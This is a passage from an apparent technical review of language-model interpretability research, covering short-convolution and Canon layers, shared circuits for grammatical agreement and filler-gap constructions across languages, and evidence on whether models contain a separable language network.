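The first two columns are for two-layer models, and the third is for models with twelve layers and about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A version of H3 that kept two attention layers reached 19.6 and beat the transformer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift, because H3 also introduced the multiplications. But H3 is the clearest case of a layer designed around the abilities that the induction circuit provides.

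Later models kept the short convolution and changed the rest. Mamba, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet all apply one after their input projections. Allen-Zhu traces it back to H3 in each case, so their link to the induction circuit comes through H3. The original GLA did not have the convolution, and its designers added it to the code later. When Allen-Zhu removed it from Mamba2, performance on artificial reasoning tasks fell to about the level of GLA without one, so much of Mamba2's advantage seems to have come from the convolution.

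Some of these short-convolution designs were not modelled on the induction circuit. Primer, which applies short convolutions to a transformer's queries, keys and values, came from an automated search for better architectures in 2021, a few months before Anthropic's researchers described induction heads. RWKV, a recurrent language model, mixes each token with the one before it, and Allen-Zhu lists it separately from the designs that follow H3.

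### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu began from the recall problem A B … A, and from the observation that an attention layer is an extravagant way to pass information to a neighbour. His solution, the Canon layer, computes

h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3},

where h_t is the vector at token t. Each w is a vector, so every coordinate has its own four weights. Using the same four weights for all coordinates can make a model worse, perhaps because the neighbours' vectors then become hard to tell apart. The layer can go in four places, which are before the attention heads, after their projections to queries, keys and values, before the MLP block, and inside it. Using all four adds at most 0.15% to the parameters of the larger transformers.

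The argument for why recall needs two attention layers is the same for Canon layers as for the induction circuit, but Canon layers also grew out of Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments in which heads simply averaged the last few tokens. The code for the convolution came from H3.

In the copying test with 500 tokens, one attention layer plus Canon layers did as well as two attention layers, again with vectors of only 16 numbers. In Allen-Zhu's harder test, the model gets a shuffled list of links between items and must find the item k links away from a starting point. A 12-layer transformer trained on up to eight links had almost no success at four links. With Canon layers, its accuracy was above 50% at eight links.

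As Allen-Zhu argues, saving one attention layer per recall cannot explain so large a gain. Two further results suggest that the induction circuit is not the main explanation. Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the benefit, and in some cases they sped up the learning of longer chains but not of single links. Even convolutions with fixed random weights helped a good deal. Allen-Zhu suggests that direct connections between neighbouring tokens make it easier for training to correct earlier layers and earlier tokens, so the model builds longer chains on shorter ones sooner. An ordinary transformer might learn to do the same with enough training.

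The benefit was at first hard to see on ordinary text. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing only the random starting point moved scores by 2 to 4 points, which hid any effect on standard transformers. A follow-up, Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), used 64 training runs with at least ten times as much text. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, after training on a trillion tokens.

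| Model | 1.3B, without → with Canon | 3B, without → with Canon | 8B, without → with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.5 → 47.0 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 60.6 → 62.4 |
| GLA5 (improved GLA) | 44.8 → 50.6 | 53.7 → 56.9 | 61.3 → 63.0 |
| GDN2 (improved Gated DeltaNet) | 47.2 → 50.2 | 56.5 → 58.2 | 63.1 → 64.0 |
| Mamba2 | 45.4 → 43.1 | 53.5 → 55.7 | 61.6 → 61.6 |

At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the final score of the one without them. The convolutions may not account for the whole gain, because that version also applied rotary position encoding, the usual way of giving attention heads the distance between two tokens, to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. The other three architectures already had one short convolution per layer, so their results show the effect of adding more. On an average of 13 benchmarks, GDN2's lead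 over the simpler GLA5 shrank to at most 0.3 points once both had Canon layers. Allen-Zhu concludes that some elaborate recurrent designs may mostly provide a way to mix neighbouring tokens.

Convolution does not replace the second head, however. In another of his tests, the model reads five people's birth years, separated by unrelated text, and must give the first person's. The question repeats the wording of the statement, so a transformer could answer it by induction. With about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, both 8-billion-parameter transformers were right more than 97% of the time, but the best of the models without attention was right only 68.2% of the time, despite its short convolutions. Its memory was large enough for five names and dates, so the difficulty is probably that it must learn to store them before the question appears, whereas attention can search the earlier text afterwards.

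### Large models with built-in copying

Developers have since added short convolutions to much larger transformers. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters that Thinking Machines Lab released in 2026, applies them to the keys, the values, and the outputs of the attention and MLP components. According to vLLM, whose software runs the model, each of the 66 layers has four of these convolutions, and each covers four tokens. The open model Marin 535B also convolves its keys. Both models' key convolutions are wider versions of the smeared key, but Thinking Machines Lab cites efficiency and performance on long texts, not induction, as the reasons for its changes to the standard design.

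*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) goes further by adding a dedicated head that performs the whole function of finding earlier matches and copying what followed. Models of 1.7 billion parameters with this head repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the distance between the copies grew. The rest of the network also learned fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 on sequences of 128 tokens, and usually concentrated the behaviour in one of them. Copying is thus separable enough that the rest of a network largely stops learning it when a dedicated head does it. The ordinary models spread copying over a dozen or more heads, much as InceptionV1 learned its curve detector ten times.

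## Whether grammatical phenomena share the same units

The induction circuit continues any repeated sequence, grammatical or not. Agreement is a more clearly linguistic function. Verbs agree with their subjects, determiners with their nouns ("these keys", not "this keys"), and anaphors, such as "himself", with the person they refer to. A language model could use one mechanism for all three types of agreement or learn a separate one for each.

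Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the units that respond to these and other grammatical rules. They tested 67 English phenomena in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

### Finding the units for one phenomenon

The sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. The researchers ran both through the model and recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last token. Each coordinate of each vector counts as a unit, so GPT2-XL, with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, has 76,800 units. For every unit they computed

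t = (ḡ − ū) / √(s_g²/n + s_u²/n),

where ḡ and ū are its average activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ignoring the sign, s_g and s_u are the standard deviations, and n is the number of sentences of each kind. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.0, both standard deviations are 0.5 and n is 1,000, then t is about 8.9. The 1% of units with the highest t, 768 in GPT2-XL, became the set for that phenomenon. The procedure adapts one that other researchers had used to look for units that handle language in general.

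To check that the sets were stable, the researchers selected units separately from each half of the sentence pairs. The two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, whereas two random sets would share about 1%. As a control, they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical. The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the method does not simply pick units that are unusually active or variable in any sentence.

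The researchers then removed each set and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in new pairs. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Units removed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Two models account for much of the main result. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while the other five lost 3.9 on average and DeepSeek only 0.8. The last row is a weaker check than it appears, because the researchers inserted one average over all units and layers instead of each unit's own. That overall average was close to zero in five of the models, so the test nearly repeated the zero ablation.

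Each set of units was tested only on the phenomenon it came from. Removing the units for subject-verb agreement might impair the model's handling of questions and relative clauses just as much, so the experiment does not show that these phenomena rely on separate units.

### Which phenomena overlap

Across all 2,211 pairs of phenomena, the overlap between their sets of units ranged from almost nothing to 86%. BLiMP groups its phenomena into 12 categories, and the three agreement categories were the most coherent. Phenomena involving quantifiers or irregular word forms shared few units with others in their own category, although each had a stable set of its own.

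| Sets compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement phenomena with one another | 69% |
| Subject-verb agreement phenomena with one another | 40% |
| Anaphor agreement phenomena with one another | 23% |
| Different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and swapped words (control) | 13% |
| Agreement and other grammatical phenomena | 6–8% |

For the control in the table, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The overlap was somewhat lower, at 13%, and they conclude that agreement units respond mainly to syntax. But 13% is close to the lower end of the range for different types of agreement, and higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical errors. Many of the units that the types of agreement share could therefore be responding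 to an unexpected word.

No unit belonged to the sets for all 67 phenomena, which the researchers take as evidence against general syntax units. But the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, belonged to 52, and a unit that misses the 1% cut-off for a phenomenon may still contribute to it. The list of phenomena is also incomplete, since BLiMP covers only part of English syntax, according to the review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026).

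How the researchers recorded activations also limits what the overlaps mean. A model has to choose between "are" and "is" right after "The keys", but they recorded at the end of the sentence, after any error had occurred. A unit that responds to plural subjects might have similar values after "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and comparing the two sentences would then miss it. Values also persist in the residual stream, so the same coordinate can be counted as a separate unit in each of ten successive layers.

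*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) argues that measuring whole layers hides the separate roles of attention and MLP blocks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly address this objection in an additional analysis that searched the outputs of each block type separately. They found agreement units mostly in MLP blocks, with those for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement concentrated in the final layers. Units for questions and similar constructions were more often in attention outputs and in early layers.

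### Russian, Chinese and a wider set of languages

The researchers repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. Units were again stable. The overlap between halves averaged 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese, compared with 83% for English in the same model. Agreement categories were again among the most coherent, though not all of them stood out.

The sets overlapped much less across languages. Russian agreement units overlapped with English ones by 10% on average, and Chinese ones by only 2.2%, not far above chance. However, the Chinese tests cover different rules, including one for classifiers, words that link a number to a noun and depend partly on the noun's meaning.

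A larger comparison covered 90 languages but used only subject-verb number agreement. The overlap in units ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. For 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, the researchers also calculated how similar each pair was in syntax, and found that more similar languages shared more units. Closely related languages also share vocabulary, which could explain part of this pattern.

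### The circuit for subject-verb agreement

These results locate units without showing how they connect across layers. Two sets could share half their units even if the model computed their activations differently. Research on circuits traces these connections, mostly for subject-verb agreement.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoder features to trace subject-verb agreement in four sentence structures in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") shared many features with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). Both overlapped less with the circuits for simple sentences and for agreement inside a relative clause. The model thus reuses many of the same features, and so many of the same directions, when a phrase or clause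 separates the subject from its verb.

Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Newer attribution methods have narrowed this difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits of MLP neurons as sparse as those made of features.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reduces the main pathway in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and pass the signal through the layers. The head then carries it to the last token, almost entirely along a single direction. The other eight neurons, at the last token, promote or suppress the matching verb.

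To test the circuit, they measured the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. It averaged 3.48 in the intact model. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered it to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Replacing them instead with activations from the sentence with the other subject ("keys" for "key") lowered it to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have brought it to −3.48, so the circuit accounts for (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83% of the effect.

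Although the researchers had found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, it worked about as well on others:

| Between subject and verb | Score lost with averaged activations | Effect of swapped activations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, noun as its subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, noun as its object | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
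| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

In the larger model, the same components serve several constructions, including simple sentences, which overlapped less with the others in the smaller model. The circuit failed when the researchers appended an adverb to the prompt, and it does not carry the whole number signal, since another head carries part of it. The researchers also chose some of the neurons by hand, so the procedure would not transfer directly to another task.

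The parts that do this work change during training, and the model can keep the ability when they do. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but it then relied on two heads other than the one that matters most at the end of training. That head became the most important by step 18,000, with little change in accuracy, and the neurons switched to it gradually. None of ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

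### Questions, relative clauses and other filler-gap constructions

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes earlier. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. Relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") work similarly, so many theories of grammar treat all three as variants of one structure.

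Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models do too. They used seven such constructions and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him", while "I know who the man liked" can end there. If b is a vector from the sentence without a filler and s the matching vector from the sentence with one, they replaced b with

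b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a,

where a is a direction of length one. This copies the value along a from s and leaves the rest of b alone. With b = (2, 5), s = (7, 1) and a = (1, 0), for example, b′ is (7, 5). Training adjusted only a, so that the model would end the sentence where it would otherwise have predicted "him".

A direction trained on six filler-gap constructions also worked on a seventh that it had not been trained on. It had significantly less effect on two control tasks, one of them subject-verb agreement. This is good evidence that filler-gap constructions share a direction and that agreement mostly uses a different one. The shared direction is not fully abstract, because it worked less well when "who" became "what", even within one construction. Directions trained on frequent constructions tended to work on others, and rare constructions tended to benefit from this transfer.

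The transfer was also weaker with nested clauses. In a sentence such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction trained on single clauses worked as far as "nurse", where the sentence still looks like a single clause. Its effect dropped at "said" and recovered by "liked". This only partly matches what one would expect from a circuit that handles every level of nesting the same way.

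Two later studies extend the finding. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the same method to a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 12. Their results suggest that the model learns a shared mechanism for questions and fronted objects ("This robot, the student made"), though the mechanism varies with the particular words. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that attention heads identified on sentences with an object gap also helped with subject gaps, gaps after prepositions and longer dependencies. The interventions improved subject-verb agreement only when a phrase separated the subject from its verb.

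Kryvosheieva and colleagues contrast their results with those on filler-gap constructions, but both sets of results can be right. A direction in a space of 2,000 dimensions can have a small component in every coordinate, so no single coordinate needs to rank in the top 1%. Low overlap between units therefore does not rule out a common mechanism. Different heads or neurons can also write to the same direction.

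### The same mechanism in several languages

Comparing languages is a stricter test of generality because nearly all the words change while the grammatical function can stay the same. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found that one attention head in Gemma 2B was the most important for subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. The head passes the subject's number to a neuron in the same layer. That neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

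The number signal is a direction in the head's output. The researchers calculated this direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones, which turned singular predictions into plural ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and the other top predictions hardly changed. The two languages therefore share both the components and the direction. In two other Gemma models, a different head has the same role. Those models use the same algorithm as Gemma 2B, but nobody has shown that their parts are interchangeable.

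In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They gave each model a verb and a pronoun and asked for the verb's present tense. They then patched every attention head in turn and compared the resulting maps of important heads. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, while languages without such changes had different ones. The map for English was closer to those of the first group when the verb needed its "-s" ending.

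This suggests that the heads respond to the grammatical requirement, not just to the language. However, the prompts resemble entries in a conjugation table, so some heads may retrieve a verb form without finding the subject of a sentence. Shared heads also divided their attention similarly across languages, but the researchers distinguished only the pronoun, the verb and everything else. Most attention went to "everything else" in every group, so high similarity is weak evidence of a common role.

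*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared English and Chinese on two tasks other than agreement. On one of them, the task with two names and a gift, the multilingual model BLOOM-560M used largely the same heads in the same roles for both languages. The frequency with which each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and a past-tense task in English. GPT-2 and a Chinese-only model also solved the name task in nearly the same way, although they had no training text in common. These two models share only an algorithm, because their weights and internal directions developed independently.

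The other task required an English past-tense ending, which Chinese verbs do not have. A small Qwen model used the same heads to copy the verb in both languages, but needed certain late MLP blocks only for English. Removing these blocks reduced how often the right English verb was the top prediction from 58% to 18%. The Chinese rate stayed at about 25%, although such a low starting point makes the comparison less informative. The model seems to reuse the copying step and add another step for English.

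Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders to extract features from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a grammatical property such as number, gender or tense from that layer. For each property in each of up to 23 languages, they selected the 32 features that most influenced the probe. Overlap between languages reached 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing the features that served the most languages lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 64%. Removing four times as many features, including less widely shared ones, lowered it only to 61%.

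These features are directions in a single layer, so the overlap does not show that the same heads or MLP neurons produced them. A probe's reliance on a feature also does not prove that the model uses it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found, across 32 models, that probes for syntax do not explain performance on BLiMP. To test whether the model uses these features, Brinkmann and colleagues also changed them one at a time while Llama translated sentences. This often switched the tense, gender or number of the translation and usually left the other two properties alone. But the method needed activations far above normal values, sometimes produced nonsense, and often failed for some concepts.

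### Whether agreement is a module

There is a reasonable case for calling subject-verb agreement a module. One small pathway handles it across several sentence structures in Pythia-1B, and one head handles it in two languages in Gemma 2B. Removing the Pythia pathway eliminates most of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Yao and colleagues measured the effect on agreement but not on the model's other abilities, so the pathway's separability is only partly established. Its portability is untested, and the head responsible for agreement changes during training, which suggests that copying a head alone would not be enough.

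The evidence that agreement as a whole is a module is weaker. The overlap between types of agreement is real but modest, and swapped words produce nearly as much. In "these keys" the matching words are adjacent, so the model may not need the head that carries number from a distant subject, though it could still use the same plural direction. One test would be to disable the subject-verb pathway and measure determiner-noun and anaphor agreement, with filler-gap constructions as a control. If all three types of agreement failed and the model still handled the control, agreement would qualify as a module. On current evidence, agreement is better described as a family of related responses, one of which has a well-supported circuit.

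## Whether one part of the model handles language

Agreement is only one part of grammar. A model could have a much larger module that handles grammar, word forms and word meanings, while other parts of the model handle reasoning and factual knowledge. This idea comes from research on the human brain.

### The language network in the brain

*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a network of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that supports hearing, reading and producing language. The network responds to both word meanings and sentence structure, but not when people do arithmetic, follow computer code, listen to music or work out what someone else is thinking. Similarly, some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language to brain damage, usually from a stroke, can still play chess,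 solve arithmetic problems and cope with complicated social situations.

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) use this evidence to distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including word forms, agreement and word order. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. "The keys is on the table" is a formal error, and "Paris is the capital of Italy" is a functional one. They argue that a model must master both to use language as people do, and that this could require separate mechanisms for formal competence. Designers could build in this separation, or it could emerge during training.

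When they wrote, models were fluent but often reasoned badly, possibly because the models lacked this division. Hanna and colleagues note that reasoning has since improved markedly. If the division matters for ability, current models may therefore have acquired it without anyone building it in.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain separates formal from functional language use. Some critics think the claim depends too heavily on brain scans, and others doubt that the two can be separated at all. The question about models doesn't depend on who is right, because a trained network could have such a division even if the brain does not.

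### Sentences and non-words

Neuroscientists find the language network with a localiser, a test that compares a person's brain activity when reading sentences with their activity when reading lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 invented words. For each unit, meaning one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, they computed the t statistic that Kryvosheieva and colleagues later used for agreement. They called the 1% of units with the highest t statistics for sentences over invented words the model's language units. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 1,310 language units out of 131,072.

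They then set these units to zero and measured average accuracy on two grammar benchmarks and a broader test of language understanding. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% language units removed | 1% language units removed | 1% random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
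| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Like the brain's language network, the units were most active for sentences and less active for scrambled words, grammatical nonsense built from invented words, arithmetic, and C++ code. Small sets of language units also predicted people's brain activity better than random units did. That advantage disappeared when the researchers used 1% of a model's units, the largest share they removed in the ablations.

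Localisers for other abilities worked less well. To find units for demanding reasoning, the researchers compared hard sums with easy ones. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Units seemed specialised for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in four. In one Qwen model, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%.

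The language units also differ from the brain's language areas in an important way. A person with severe aphasia may still be able to do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. They point out that language is the only input these models have. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the units are specific to language or essential to everything the model does.

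### The problem of very large activations

Hanna and colleagues favour the explanation that the localiser tends to select outlier units, the few whose values are far larger than the rest. A model can fail badly if those values are rounded, let alone set to zero. Comparing language units with random ones is a weak control, because a random sample will usually miss the outliers.

Some of the results fit this objection. In Gemma-2B, removing the smallest set of language units, which had only 46 units, lowered performance by 24 points. Removing a random 0.5% of the model's units lowered performance by less than one point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. One would expect such a jump if some of the larger random samples included a unit essential to the model.

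The objection is less convincing when applied to how the units are selected. Multiplying all of a unit's values by twenty also multiplies its variation and the difference between its averages by twenty, so its t-statistic stays the same. A large activation is therefore not enough to get a unit selected. But a unit with large activations will be selected if it reliably responds more strongly to sentences, and setting it to zero may do much more harm than its role in language would explain.

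Kryvosheieva and colleagues answer the objection with their control for agreement, in which random labels produced almost no stable units. This control defends the original localiser less well, because sentences differ from lists of non-words in many more ways than two versions of one sentence differ from each other.

Another difficulty is that different measures of importance select different units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of them the English neurons were not reliably specific to English. Using another measure of importance reversed this asymmetry. The paper concludes only that most models contain some language-specific structure.

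How the damage is measured also matters. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons, chosen for their link to grammatical categories such as noun and verb, changed the category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when random neurons were disabled. But a model that had stopped working would also often produce a word of a different category, so this result doesn't establish that the damage was limited to grammar.

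### Neurons that change the answer

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of using the localiser. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They scored every MLP neuron with the estimate used in edge attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

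Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. For language, the figures were 9.9% and 1.0%. The neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers.

The researchers then replaced the neurons for one task with their values from the alternative prompt while the model performed another task. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

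| Neurons replaced | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The language neurons look selective, but part of this apparent selectivity comes from patching, which detects only what differs between two prompts. A neuron that responds to grammar will have almost the same value for 86 plus 15 as for 86 plus 16, so swapping the values has little effect, even if the model could not read the problem without that neuron.

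Zero ablation does not have this flaw, and Han and colleagues used it as a check in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the neurons for one language task lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on tasks in other domains. With mean ablation, the drops were 6.2 and 0.6 points. These effects are smaller but better evidence of separability because, unlike the units from the localiser, these neurons can be removed without disabling the model. In an example that removed a much larger set of neurons, the model without its language neurons correctly explained how heat affects a rubber band but made grammatical mistakes. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong.

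Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which alone could lead them to use similar neurons. To test this, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the result with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best text-based grouping scored 0.39, and the grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. In GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, grouping by shared neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

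The main weakness is the choice of language tasks. Five of the eight test agreement, three of them between determiners and nouns, and a sixth requires choosing between singular and plural. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of agreement share units, so much of the overlap within the language domain may reflect agreement or grammatical number rather than a general language network.

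### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues tested a more varied set of tasks. They also argue that removing units can show that a model needs them, but not that they are enough to do the task. A circuit has to meet both conditions. The researchers chose five formal and five functional tasks:

| Task | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal* | | |
| Subject-verb agreement | Syntax | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" |
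| Gendered pronouns | Syntax | "Maria said that" → "she" |
| Negative polarity | Syntax | "The customer that the managers liked has" → "never", not "ever" |
| Hypernymy | Word meaning | "Roses are a type of" → "flower" |
| Wug test | Word forms | One "trult", two → "trults" |
| *Functional* | | |
| Two names and a gift | Tracking a situation | Alice, who is with Bob, gives water to → "Bob" |
| Entity tracking | Tracking a situation | Naming what is in one of several boxes |
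| Coloured objects | Tracking a situation | Naming the colour of one of several objects |
| Greater-than | Reasoning | A war from 1842 to 18… → 43 or later |
| Capitals | Factual knowledge | "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |

They also included the reverse of the last task, naming the country given its capital. They studied Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and found each circuit with EAP-IG on 500 examples, with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On average, the circuits for coloured objects contained 3.00% of the edges, over four times as many as those for subject-verb agreement.

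Nearly all pairs of circuits had low overlap, with a median of 0.11 across all pairs and only 0.15 between two formal circuits. If models had a language network like the brain's, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between the two tasks about capitals, which are almost the same task. The three tasks about tracking a situation averaged 0.27. Grouping the tasks by their patterns of overlap put agreement, negative polarity and the wug test in one cluster, but the task closest to that cluster was greater-than. Hypernymy joined the tasks about tracking a situation.

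The functional circuits could contain a hidden language network, because the functional tasks are also written in sentences. The researchers therefore measured how much of each formal circuit the functional circuits contained. The functional circuits contained much of the small circuits for agreement and pronouns, but not of the larger ones for negative polarity and hypernymy. The researchers also tested two tasks without sentences, which were repeating the last of four random tokens and, only in Llama-3, simple arithmetic. The results were similar. The circuits for these two tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, so sentences alone do not account for the overlap between formal and functional tasks.

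Every MLP block belonged to the circuit for every task, and nearly all the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone. It extends through the whole model, so it isn't an early stage that processes the text before more specialised parts do. Removing it from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The researchers consider the backbone the main source of overlap, which is hard to reconcile with such a small drop. If two circuits shared half their edges, their overlap would be at least 0.33, so many of the removed edges must have differed between tasks. The circuits probably use the same MLP blocks with different connections between them.

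Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result:

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. The two tasks about capitals formed another, apart from the remaining functional tasks. The researchers repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole components (nodes) and with circuits made of single coordinates of each component's output, which they call neurons. The formal tasks again did not form a group by overlap, but they stood out more clearly in cross-task faithfulness. Among the node circuits, those for agreement and negative polarity performed each other's tasks and also did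 fairly well on pronouns and the wug test. Node circuits are less precise, however, because they contain about a quarter of the model, and keeping a component means keeping nearly all its connections.

### How both results can be true

Suppose two formal circuits have 100 edges each and share 26 of them. Their overlap is 26/174, or 0.15. If one of them shares 20 edges with a functional circuit of the same size, that overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. The two medians thus differ by only six shared edges out of a hundred. But those six might include the edges that carry a noun's plurality to the end of the sentence, while the other 20 might contribute a little to every task without being enough for any of them, a difference that only cross-task faithfulness would reveal.

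Unstable extraction could also lower the overlap, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted agreement circuits from smaller models using another search method, the circuits overlapped far more than 0.15.

Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of whether two tasks use similar mechanisms, because the parts that matter most affect it most. It is more informative about modularity than overlap is, since a module must perform its function, not just contain the same parts each time. But a typical formal circuit retains only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, while the researchers required 85% from a circuit on its own task. The formal tasks resemble one another more than they resemble the functional ones, but their circuits are not interchangeable.

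The sharper division that Han and colleagues found is probably due in part to how few neurons they selected. When they kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, close to the medians of 0.15 and 0.11 for edges. A circuit that must perform a task by itself needs many general-purpose parts, which a short list of the most influential neurons can leave out. The studies also used different models and counted different things, so the similar numbers may be partly a coincidence.

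Ablation tests whether a part can be removed from a working model without harming anything else, which overlap and cross-task faithfulness do not test. Hanna and colleagues compare overlap to brain scans, and cross-task faithfulness to experiments in which people do two tasks at once. Ablation is the counterpart of aphasia. The best ablation evidence comes from Han and colleagues, whose zero ablation harmed other language tasks about twelve times as much as tasks in other domains. This result supports the existence of a separable set of neurons for closely related grammatical tasks.

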